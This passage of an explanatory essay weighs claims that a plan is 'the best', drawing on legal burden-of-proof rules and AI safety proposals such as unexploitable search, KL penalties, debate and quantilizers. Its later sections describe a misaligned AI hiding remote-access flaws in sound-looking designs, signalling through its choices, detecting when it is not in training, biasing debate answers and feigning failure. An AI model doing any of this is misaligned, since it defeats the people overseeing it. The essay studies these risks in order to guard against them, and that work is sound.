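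McGreivy and Hakim also found evidence of widespread reporting biases. Researchers left out results that went badly, and studies with disappointing results were less likely to be published. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one and wins on each test problem half the time. Over ten problems, it has a 99.9% chance of winning at least once, so a researcher who reports only the wins will nearly always have something to report.

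Davis's complaint about how AlphaEvolve's successes were reported concerns one case, and the 79% figure comes from one field, so neither shows how often AI systems would choose weak alternatives to compare their own plans against.

A comparison deserves more weight if someone other than the claimant chooses the alternatives and the claimant reports every comparison it made. The claimant should also put as much effort into improving the alternatives as into its own plan. Hays and colleagues suggest that their stopping rule could help researchers show a journal's referee that they had searched hard enough for good baseline settings. The researchers would draw settings at random until another draw was unlikely to improve the baseline much.

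### Who has to produce the alternative

American courts have faced the same question about products. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, which many states follow at least in part, usually requires someone who says a defective design injured them to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. They don't need a prototype, since an expert's description of a feasible design can be enough. This requirement may not apply to products so dangerous and of so little use that nobody should sell them.

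California has a different rule. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), if an injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court reasoned that manufacturers know far more than their customers about whether other designs are feasible and what they would cost.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers employment rules that treat everyone alike but affect one group worse, which lawyers call disparate impact. In these cases, the law divides the burden of proof into three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out.

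1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker shows that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would reduce the impact.

How good the alternative must be is disputed. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US government on the law, concluded in June 2026 that the worker must present evidence of an available, equally effective alternative, and that the employer need only show that its practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. This would make the second step much easier for employers and leave workers with more to prove in the third.

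The opinion is the executive branch's legal position and doesn't bind the courts. The three steps are in the statute, and no agency can repeal them, as National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) points out. Workers can still bring such claims themselves, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026).

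The position on lending has changed more. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact claims (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule took effect on 21 July. It leaves state laws and the Fair Housing Act unchanged, so the claims remain possible for most home loans (Mondaq, *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). Two organisations sued over the lending rule on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

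When a lender or employer uses an AI model, the alternative can be another model. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) proves that finding a model that is as useful but has a smaller gap between groups is NP-hard in general. The paper argues that this will rarely stop anyone in practice, because such models exist in most reasonable settings and simple searches can find some of them. In its experiments, randomly generating models of the same type sometimes produced one that was as useful and had a smaller gap on new data.

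A rival model can also be too easy to produce. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that approves every applicant in the lender's original data who repaid, and every later applicant. It is perfectly accurate on the original data and has no gap among the later applicants, but it would be useless to the lender. Less extreme models can also fit past data but fail on new applicants. Developers usually detect this by testing a model on data they have held back, but a court has no such data for comparing the two models. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the court must judge whether the rival is reasonable, partly by comparing its complexity with the original's.

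Ruling out a less discriminatory model is harder than finding one. For some simpler kinds of model, it may be possible to find the least discriminatory one and certify it as such, but only for the data at hand. For other kinds, the stopping rule can show that more retraining is unlikely to help, though someone might still do better with other data or a different design.

In competitive policy debate, one side proposes a plan and the other may answer with a counterplan, which it has to produce itself and show to be a reason to reject the plan. The proposing side can reply that the judge could adopt both. Suppose the plan is worth 10, the counterplan 8 and the two together 15. Then the counterplan is no reason to reject the plan, and the proposing side wins that argument. But if the proposing side had claimed that its plan alone was the best available, its own reply would refute that claim,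 because doing both is better.

| Setting | Who has to produce an alternative | What happens if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Product design, under the 1998 restatement | The injured person | The claim usually fails |
| Product design in California | Nobody, but the manufacturer may have to justify its design | The manufacturer loses if it can't justify the design |
| Employment | The worker, once the employer has justified the practice | The employer wins |
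| Policy debate | The opposing side, if it wants to use one | The judge compares the plan with doing nothing new |

In each of these settings, the lack of an alternative decides who wins the case or the debate, but it doesn't show that the design, practice or plan is the best.

### When the claimant should carry the burden

Leaving the search to the challenger works badly when the claimant has most of the information. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) describes this problem in discrimination claims, where plaintiffs were poorly placed to know whether alternatives existed and defendants had little incentive to look. The paper argues that companies should make reasonable efforts to search for a less discriminatory model, because one will exist in nearly every case.

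The same reasoning applies to the hospital. The AI system has already considered many designs and can easily consider more, while the engineer may not have time to draw even one. For her to rely on its claim, the system should show her which designs it considered, how it chose them and every comparison it made, including those its own design lost. If it can't, she may still use the design, but she should treat "the best available" as unproven. The claimant should also bear the burden of proof when it chose the rival plans itself.

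The common objection is that a claimant can't search forever. Hays and colleagues quote a financial services blog's complaint that nobody had proposed any limit on the search for less discriminatory models. A stopping rule sets a limit because the lender can calculate in advance the most models it could have to train. The engineer could likewise require the system to find 80% of the planted designs that save more than €20,000. If the system met that standard and then found nothing better than its own design, the challenger would have to produce a better one.

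If a system may be holding back, its search record is not enough, however good it looks. The engineer should have someone else plant the tests and run at least part of the search, at the claimant's expense. The challenger should carry more of the burden when he has the relevant knowledge, such as what a local supplier would charge for a generator.

The engineer can decide how thorough the search must be by choosing how much doubt she will accept. Suppose she wants the probability that a better design exists to fall to 0.05 after the search finds none. If she starts at 0.5, she needs a search with about a 95% chance of finding a better design if one exists (d). If she starts at 0.9 because the system has made many false claims before, she needs a d of about 99.4%.

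## Asking for good enough instead of best

The engineer may be unable to get a search that would find 99.4% of better designs, but she may not need one. She needs a power supply that works and doesn't waste much money. The system can claim that its design meets those needs without making claims about every other possible design for the hospital.

Four weaker claims can replace "this is the best". The table applies each one to the selection of A and D, which is worth 46. This selection isn't the best, because B and C together are worth 47.

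| Claim | What the judge has to check | A with D |
|---|---|---|
| It meets a fixed standard | The plan's own score, and that nobody moved the standard after seeing the plan | Passes a standard of 45 |
| It beats a named baseline | Both scores under the same conditions, and that the baseline is a serious one | Beats last year's selection, C with D, by 7 |
| It lies within a stated distance of the best | The plan's score and the proof of a bound | Reaches at least 93.8% of the best, given the bound of 49 |
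| It resists improvement under a stated search budget | That someone capable spent the whole budget and reported every result | Survives all eight single additions, removals and swaps |

All four claims are true. A funder who needed a worth of 45 has it, and has given up one unit without knowing.

The 93.8% is 46 divided by 49, the upper bound that the judge gets by charging each project for the budget it uses. The true figure is 46/47, or 97.9%, but she would need a tighter bound to know that. Percentages also depend on where the scale starts. If the funder also runs a programme worth 100 regardless of what she selects, and includes it in the total, the same plan scores 146 out of at most 149, or about 98%. The difference of 3 between the plan's score and the bound stays the same, so it is the safer figure to write into the terms.

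Claiming that no better plan can be found within a search budget doesn't rule out better plans that take a longer search to find. None of the eight single changes to A with D improves on it, but a challenger with time to try all sixteen selections will find a better one.

### Satisficing

The American economist and political scientist Herbert Simon named this way of choosing "satisficing" in 1956. A year earlier he had described a house seller who sets an acceptable price for each day and sells as soon as an offer reaches it, without comparing all the offers he might get. Simon thought people choose this way because they lack the information and computing power to do anything else. He and James March later compared it to searching a haystack for a needle sharp enough to sew with, when finding the sharpest needle would mean going through all the hay.

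In Simon's account, the standard for what counts as good enough rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they aren't. That is sensible for someone selling a house, but it is risky when an AI system does the searching, because the system would face a lower standard if it held back its good plans. The judge should at least fix in advance how far the standard may fall.

Simon also pointed out that people can look for the best option in a simplified model of the world or a satisfactory one in a more realistic model. If the task description leaves out half of what the hospital could do, a design proved optimal for it is optimal only in a simplified model. A design that merely meets the standard in the real building may serve the hospital better.

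The International Planning Competition, in which programs work out sequences of actions, judged optimal and satisficing planners separately as early as 2004. In the optimal track, a program scores only for plans of the lowest possible cost. In the satisficing track, its score since 2008 has been the lowest known cost divided by the cost of its own plan, so a plan that costs 50 earns 0.8 points if the lowest known cost is 40. This differs slightly from what Simon meant, because a lower-cost plan always earns more. The 2018 competition added a track with a fixed cost limit, which is closer to his idea. Separating the tracks makes sense because, as with the 20 lights, proving that a plan is the best can take far more work than finding it.

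### Setting the standard

The engineer can calculate a standard from what another design would cost her and what it might save. Let c be the cost of getting one more design and X the price of that design, which she doesn't know yet. She should accept any design priced at r or less, where r satisfies

c = the average of max(0, r − X).

At that price, the expected saving from one more design just pays for getting it.

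Suppose prices are spread evenly between €2 million and €3 million, and r is 2 + x, in millions. The next design is cheaper than r with probability x, and a cheaper design saves x/2 on average, so the expected saving is x²/2. If a design costs €5,000 to draw up, the expected saving equals that cost when x²/2 = 0.005, which gives x = 0.1. She should therefore accept any design priced up to €2.1 million, and can expect to look at about ten designs.

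Higher stakes call for a stricter standard. If ten hospitals will build the same design, every saving counts ten times.

| Cost of drawing up a design | Accept up to, for one hospital | Accept up to, for ten hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| €5,000 | €2.10 million | €2.03 million |
| €20,000 | €2.20 million | €2.06 million |

The calculation assumes that she knows how prices are spread. If a few designs of an unusual kind cost €1 million and she hasn't heard of them, her standard will be too lenient, and the calculation won't show this. When she doesn't know the spread, she can use a stopping rule like the one for lenders, which uses the results so far to put an upper limit on the expected gain from searching further.

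The standard for reliability should depend on how much harm a failure would do. If a blackout would do €40 million of harm, she should be willing to pay up to €20,000 a year to halve an annual risk of one in 1,000. She shouldn't accept a less reliable design just because the search has become tedious.

### When the weaker claim is no easier

Lowering the standard makes some problems steadily easier, but not all. In the funder's problem, finding the best selection is NP-hard, but fast methods can get within any fixed percentage of it. For round trips with arbitrary distances, accepting a trip within a fixed percentage of the shortest doesn't help in the worst case, however large the percentage.

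In 1997, the Swedish computer scientist Johan Håstad showed that a slightly higher standard can make an easy task hard. He studied the kind of scheduling problem described earlier, in which each condition lists three yes-or-no decisions and tossing coins meets 7/8 of the conditions on average. With eight million conditions, coins will meet about seven million. Håstad proved that for any fixed fraction above 7/8, such as 88%, finding a plan that meets that fraction of the conditions is NP-hard, which means that in the worst case it is as hard as any problem in NP. This is true even when a plan that meets every condition is guaranteed to exist.

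The proof shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish problems where some plan meets every condition from problems where no plan meets more than slightly over 7/8 of them. A plan that meets 7/8 of the conditions is at least 7/8 as good as the best, since no plan can meet more than all of them. But to prove that such a plan is at least 88% as good as the best, the claimant has to prove that no plan meets every condition. If every true claim of this kind had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, so the claimant may have no short proof to give the judge even for this weaker claim.

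Judging whether a plan meets a fixed standard can also be harder than comparing it with another plan. If the judgment rests on someone's opinion, that person may find it easy to say which of two housing policies is better but very hard to say whether either is good enough.

### When many plans pass

The selections A with D and B with C both pass a standard of 45. If the funder lowers the standard to 39, four selections pass. A hospital might have thousands of acceptable designs, and the AI system usually chooses among them. A misaligned system, one whose aims differ from its users', could pick a design whose controller an outsider can log in to, and an engineer who checked the load, the wiring and the price would find nothing wrong.

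*Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) calls this the exploitable search problem. It concerns tasks where no single failure is a catastrophe but small choices add up over many answers. In the paper's example, researchers ask an AI system which experiments to run first. All its advice is sound, but it systematically fails to mention what the researchers have overlooked.

The system might use its choices to increase some hidden reward S or to send a message. If 1,024 designs score equally well, choosing one can convey ten bits, perhaps to a later copy of the system. Pfau and Irving focus mostly on the hidden reward, but they argue that a system unable to send messages through its choices will also have difficulty pursuing a hidden reward.

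This is a real argument for asking for the best. A standard of 47 leaves the funder's system no choice, because only B with C reaches it. But large problems often have many plans tied for best, and demanding the best doesn't narrow the system's choice if the judge can't verify that a plan is the best.

The natural remedy is to make the system choose at random among the good answers. Some training methods already reward randomness, but Pfau and Irving argue that finding the ideal random policy is probably intractable in most cases, and that a policy that falls short of it can become more random without becoming safer. For example, a system writing code could vary the variable names but put the same security hole in every program.

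### A game against predictable choices

Pfau and Irving propose a game between two AI systems instead.

1. Bob sees the task and secretly chooses a classifier, a rule that labels some answers "evil".
2. Alice gives her answer without seeing the rule.
3. If the rule doesn't label her answer evil, she wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins if he can produce an answer that scores about as well and that the rule doesn't label evil. Otherwise Alice wins.

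Suppose four hospital designs, W, X, Y and Z, all pass. Alice always wants W because of its controller. Bob can choose a rule that accepts only X, which makes Alice's design "evil", and then produce X and win every time. If she chooses W 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, the same rule lets her win only 10% of games. Her safest policy is to choose all four equally often, which wins her a quarter of the games whichever design Bob accepts. If both players have unlimited computing power, the only equilibrium is for Bob to accept one passing design at random and Alice to pick one at random. The "evil" label is meant to penalize Alice for being predictable and doesn't imply that her design is actually evil.

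Random choice makes Alice safe only if enough of the passing answers are harmless. Pfau and Irving assume that near every bad answer there is a good one with a similar score, as there would be if someone could remove a hidden flaw without spoiling the rest. At least half of Alice's answers are then good. (This requires a different good answer for each bad one. If three flawed designs turn into the same sound design when repaired, a random choice among the four is flawed 75% of the time.)

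The game's designers acknowledge that with unlimited computing power it would end up where the existing methods would in the ideal case, but they hope it gets there faster. Bob's rules could be short prompts to a language model, with an answer counting as evil if the prompt makes the model less likely to give it. A short prompt can describe "designs that allow remote access" but not an arbitrary renaming of variables, so the game would ignore such renamings. The game also has a weakness that the simpler methods lack, because it relies on Bob to come up with alternative answers. If he shares Alice's aims, both may withhold the good ones.

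No one knows whether the game works. In the comments, an author of the post suggested testing it by training a model to write insecure code, then training it further with the game to see whether its rate of insecure code returns to normal at a reasonable cost.

### The replies

One commenter objected that the research advice example is ordinary underperformance. If the judge could recognise the overlooked problem, she would prefer an answer that mentions it to one that doesn't, so training could reward mentioning it. The commenter thought the harder case is an answer that does well on everything anyone can check but contains a subtle security hole or a sabotaged experiment. Debate could expose many of these flaws if people recognised them once someone pointed them out, though some might be too subtle for that.

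The author who answered named two situations where comparison would fail. A model may easily find a harmful answer even though it is hard to find an explanation of the harm that people can follow. Or a series of steps may do damage only as a whole, so each step looks fine. Random choice could help in both situations, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the harm. This seems right, but the commenter was also right about the example as given. Comparison also needs a judge that isn't easily distracted by style, and many of the model judges tested so far were easily distracted by it.

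Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised a more damaging objection. If Bob's rules include "this design allows remote access", they presumably also include "this design does not allow remote access". An Alice who always produces secure designs is then predictable, so Bob can win by labelling secure designs evil and producing an insecure one that scores as well. The game would therefore push a harmless Alice towards insecure designs about half the time, and Greenblatt saw no way to reduce that to almost never.

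The author answered that if nearly all the high-scoring answers are harmless, an Alice who is always harmless is already choosing almost at random. Greenblatt replied that this relies on the ideal random policy, which the restricted set of rules was supposed to make unnecessary. The author then argued that only a few of Bob's possible rules concern safety. Most concern things like which paper a proposal draws on, and Bob does better with narrow rules than with broad ones like "secure". It is also hard to combine harmful properties without a visible loss of quality, but not hard to avoid them all.

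How much this helps depends on what the users need. Suppose each of a company's 20 designs independently has an even chance of containing a certain weakness. An attack that needs the weakness in all 20 succeeds about one time in a million, while one that needs it in only one design succeeds almost every time. The author conceded most of Greenblatt's point for the second kind of attack, where the game would need many rules that favour harmless answers. He doubted that it would have them for security holes in code.

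### Staying close to what people would do

Greenblatt prefers to penalise a system for departing from what a person would do. People take the beginnings of answers that the system has written and continue them as well and as safely as they can, and a model is trained to predict their continuations. The system then loses reward according to its KL divergence from that model, which measures how far its choices depart from the predicted ones. Few people halfway through designing a power supply would specify an obscure controller with a remote login, so a system that always did so would lose reward.

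*An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning*, a write-up of Greenblatt's ideas, explains why the person should continue text that an AI system began. A scheming model, one that behaves well only while it thinks its behaviour affects its training, can imitate people faithfully on text that people wrote. When it later notices a mistake typical of its own writing, it can conclude that it isn't in training and do as it likes. If its training includes AI-written beginnings with human continuations, it can no longer draw that conclusion from such a mistake. The write-up suggests that people write chunks of about 200 words and estimates that this costs less than ten times as much as having them write whole answers. When the model serves as the reference for a penalty, the chunks may have to be much shorter, which costs more.

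The game's author replied that Greenblatt's method would hold a system back once it was better than people at the task, and that the method needs a continuing supply of human work. He didn't want to assume such a supply for AI systems doing advanced research, but said he might prefer the method if capable people were cheap to hire. A penalty based on an ordinary language model would avoid that expense, but Greenblatt worried that such a model might be scheming or much weaker than people.

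*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) identifies a problem with the imitation itself. The system stays close to a model's prediction of what a person would do, and that prediction can be wrong. In an unfamiliar situation, a cautious predictor can't rule much out, so it overestimates how likely the person is to do something strange. A capable system can then take strange actions while staying close to the prediction.

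### Honest debaters with another aim

Debate doesn't remove this freedom, because a debater with a true claim usually has many ways to win. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice can prove that it is by choosing, from all the sound evidence, the items that also hint at neglected maintenance. The judge then reaches the right verdict but also picks up the idea that maintenance was neglected, which nobody asked about.

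The formal model uses a debate in which Alice works through a long computation and reports at each step the probability that the next bit is 1. Bob can dispute a report, and the judge then checks it by sampling. Alice also knows a hidden fact with two possible values. She adds a small amount Δ to every report if the fact has one value and subtracts Δ if it has the other.

Let d be 150 times a measure of how strongly errors in the steps can affect the result. As long as Δ is below 1/(16d), Alice's chance of winning against an honest Bob stays within 1.4 percentage points of the computation's true chance of outputting "yes". But the information in the record about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps in the debate, until there is nothing more to learn about that fact.

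If a computation's sensitivity measure is 1, then d is 150 and Δ must stay below 1/2,400. At that limit, Δ²T reaches 1 only after 5.76 million steps. The theorem doesn't specify a constant factor, so the actual number of steps could be very different, but a bias this small isn't obviously a threat in a short debate. The result also concerns only the information in the record, and doesn't establish that the judge would notice the hint or act on it.

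Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also challenge Alice's average error over the last W steps. Random errors tend to cancel out over many steps but a steady bias doesn't, so the judge can detect a bias of 1/(d√W), or 1/(16d) when W is 256. With this check, an Alice who keeps up such a bias wins at most one time in 150, while an unbiased Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. Detecting a bias half as large takes a window four times as long, which means more work for the judge. The check is designed for a bias that always points the same way, so Alice might evade it with a more complicated pattern of errors.

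### Taking the choice away from the system

Another approach is to let chance decide which plans are acceptable. *How to safely use an optimizer* proposes this for a powerful system that nobody trusts. The user picks a random hash function, which assigns each possible answer an arbitrary-looking number from 1 to m. She accepts an answer only if it meets the standard and its number is 1, and she can check both conditions herself.

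Suppose a trillion answers meet the standard and 1,000 of them are dangerous. With m at 100 million, about 10,000 answers remain. The chance that any dangerous answer remains for the system to choose is at most 1,000 divided by 100 million, or one in 100,000. The chance that no answer remains is at most one in 10,000.

The user has to pick m without knowing how many dangerous answers there are. If the system says it can't find an answer, she may be tempted to lower m, so a system could gain by pretending to fail. The UK AI Security Institute lists this danger among its open problems, along with a problem about wording. If the hash depends on the text, the system can reword a design until its hash meets the constraint. With a billion possible wordings per design, the 1,000 dangerous designs become a trillion dangerous texts. The user would then need an m far above a trillion, and an honest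 system would have to try more than a trillion texts for each one she could accept. Pfau and Irving reject random hashes because real answers can vary in so many ways that no efficient method could satisfy the constraint.

A commenter disputed the proposal's assumption that dangerous answers are rare, arguing that most plans for a large computing project are insecure unless someone works hard to secure them. A plan to cure cancer could do everything the user asked but leave a database on its default password, letting strangers copy the AI system. The proposal's author replied that removing deliberate sabotage is still very valuable and that people can guard against carelessness in ordinary ways. That is fair, but it means the random constraint protects only against harm that is rare among plans that meet the standard.

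Quantilizers, which the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, use a trusted source of plans. The source could be a set of human designers. A quantilizer takes the top fraction q of what the source produces, ranked by the yardstick, and draws one plan from it at random. Let c be any kind of harm that the yardstick leaves out, measured so that it is never below zero. Then

average c under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average c under the trusted source.

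This holds because no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If one human design in 100,000 has a dangerous flaw and the engineer draws from the cheapest 1%, the chance of a flaw is at most one in 1,000. The cheapest design of all might well be flawed, since leaving out safeguards saves money. Keeping the best of n trusted designs gives a similar guarantee, with n in place of 1/q, so the best of 59 has at most 59 times the average harm.

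The bound on expected harm also gets looser as the standard gets stricter. If one trusted plan in 100 meets the standard, choosing at random among the plans that meet it multiplies the expected harm by at most 100. A standard that only one plan in a million meets could multiply it by a million.

The guarantee is useful only if the trusted source is safe on average. If 30% of human designers leave the default password in place, the bound for the cheapest 1% is 3,000%, which rules nothing out. The guarantee also weakens when harm comes from a combination of decisions. With q at 1%, a combination of three choices that people would make one time in a billion could become a million times as likely, or one in 1,000. The guarantee is lost if a misaligned system supplies the plans.

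### Choosing a replacement

A fixed standard works well when people know how much they need and can measure it, as with the load that the generators must carry. The claim that a plan meets such a standard is also the only one of the four that the judge can settle by looking at a single plan. Fixed standards work badly for vague goals, and a lower standard leaves a system more room to pursue any aims of its own.

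A named baseline is useful when deciding whether to replace something already in use. The hospital has a power supply, knows what it costs to run, and only has to learn whether the new design would be enough of an improvement to justify the cost of switching. Someone other than the claimant should name the baseline.

When a lot of money depends on a plan and its costs add up by a known formula, as with delivery routes, timetables and budgets, it is worth asking for proof that the plan is within a set distance of the best. The judge should first find out whether proofs of the required distance exist for that kind of problem, because for some kinds, settling for slightly less than the best makes the problem no easier.

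A search budget is for cases where nobody can prove a limit on how good a plan could be, such as neural-network architectures and most policies. It takes the most work to check, because the judge has to know how good the searcher was.

The hospital could use several of these methods at once. It could set fixed standards for load and reliability, ask for a lower price than that of its present supply, and give an outside challenger a month to find a saving of more than €20,000. If the hospital suspects that the system has aims of its own, it should get candidate designs from people it trusts, use the system's design only to compare prices, and pick at random from the candidates that pass.
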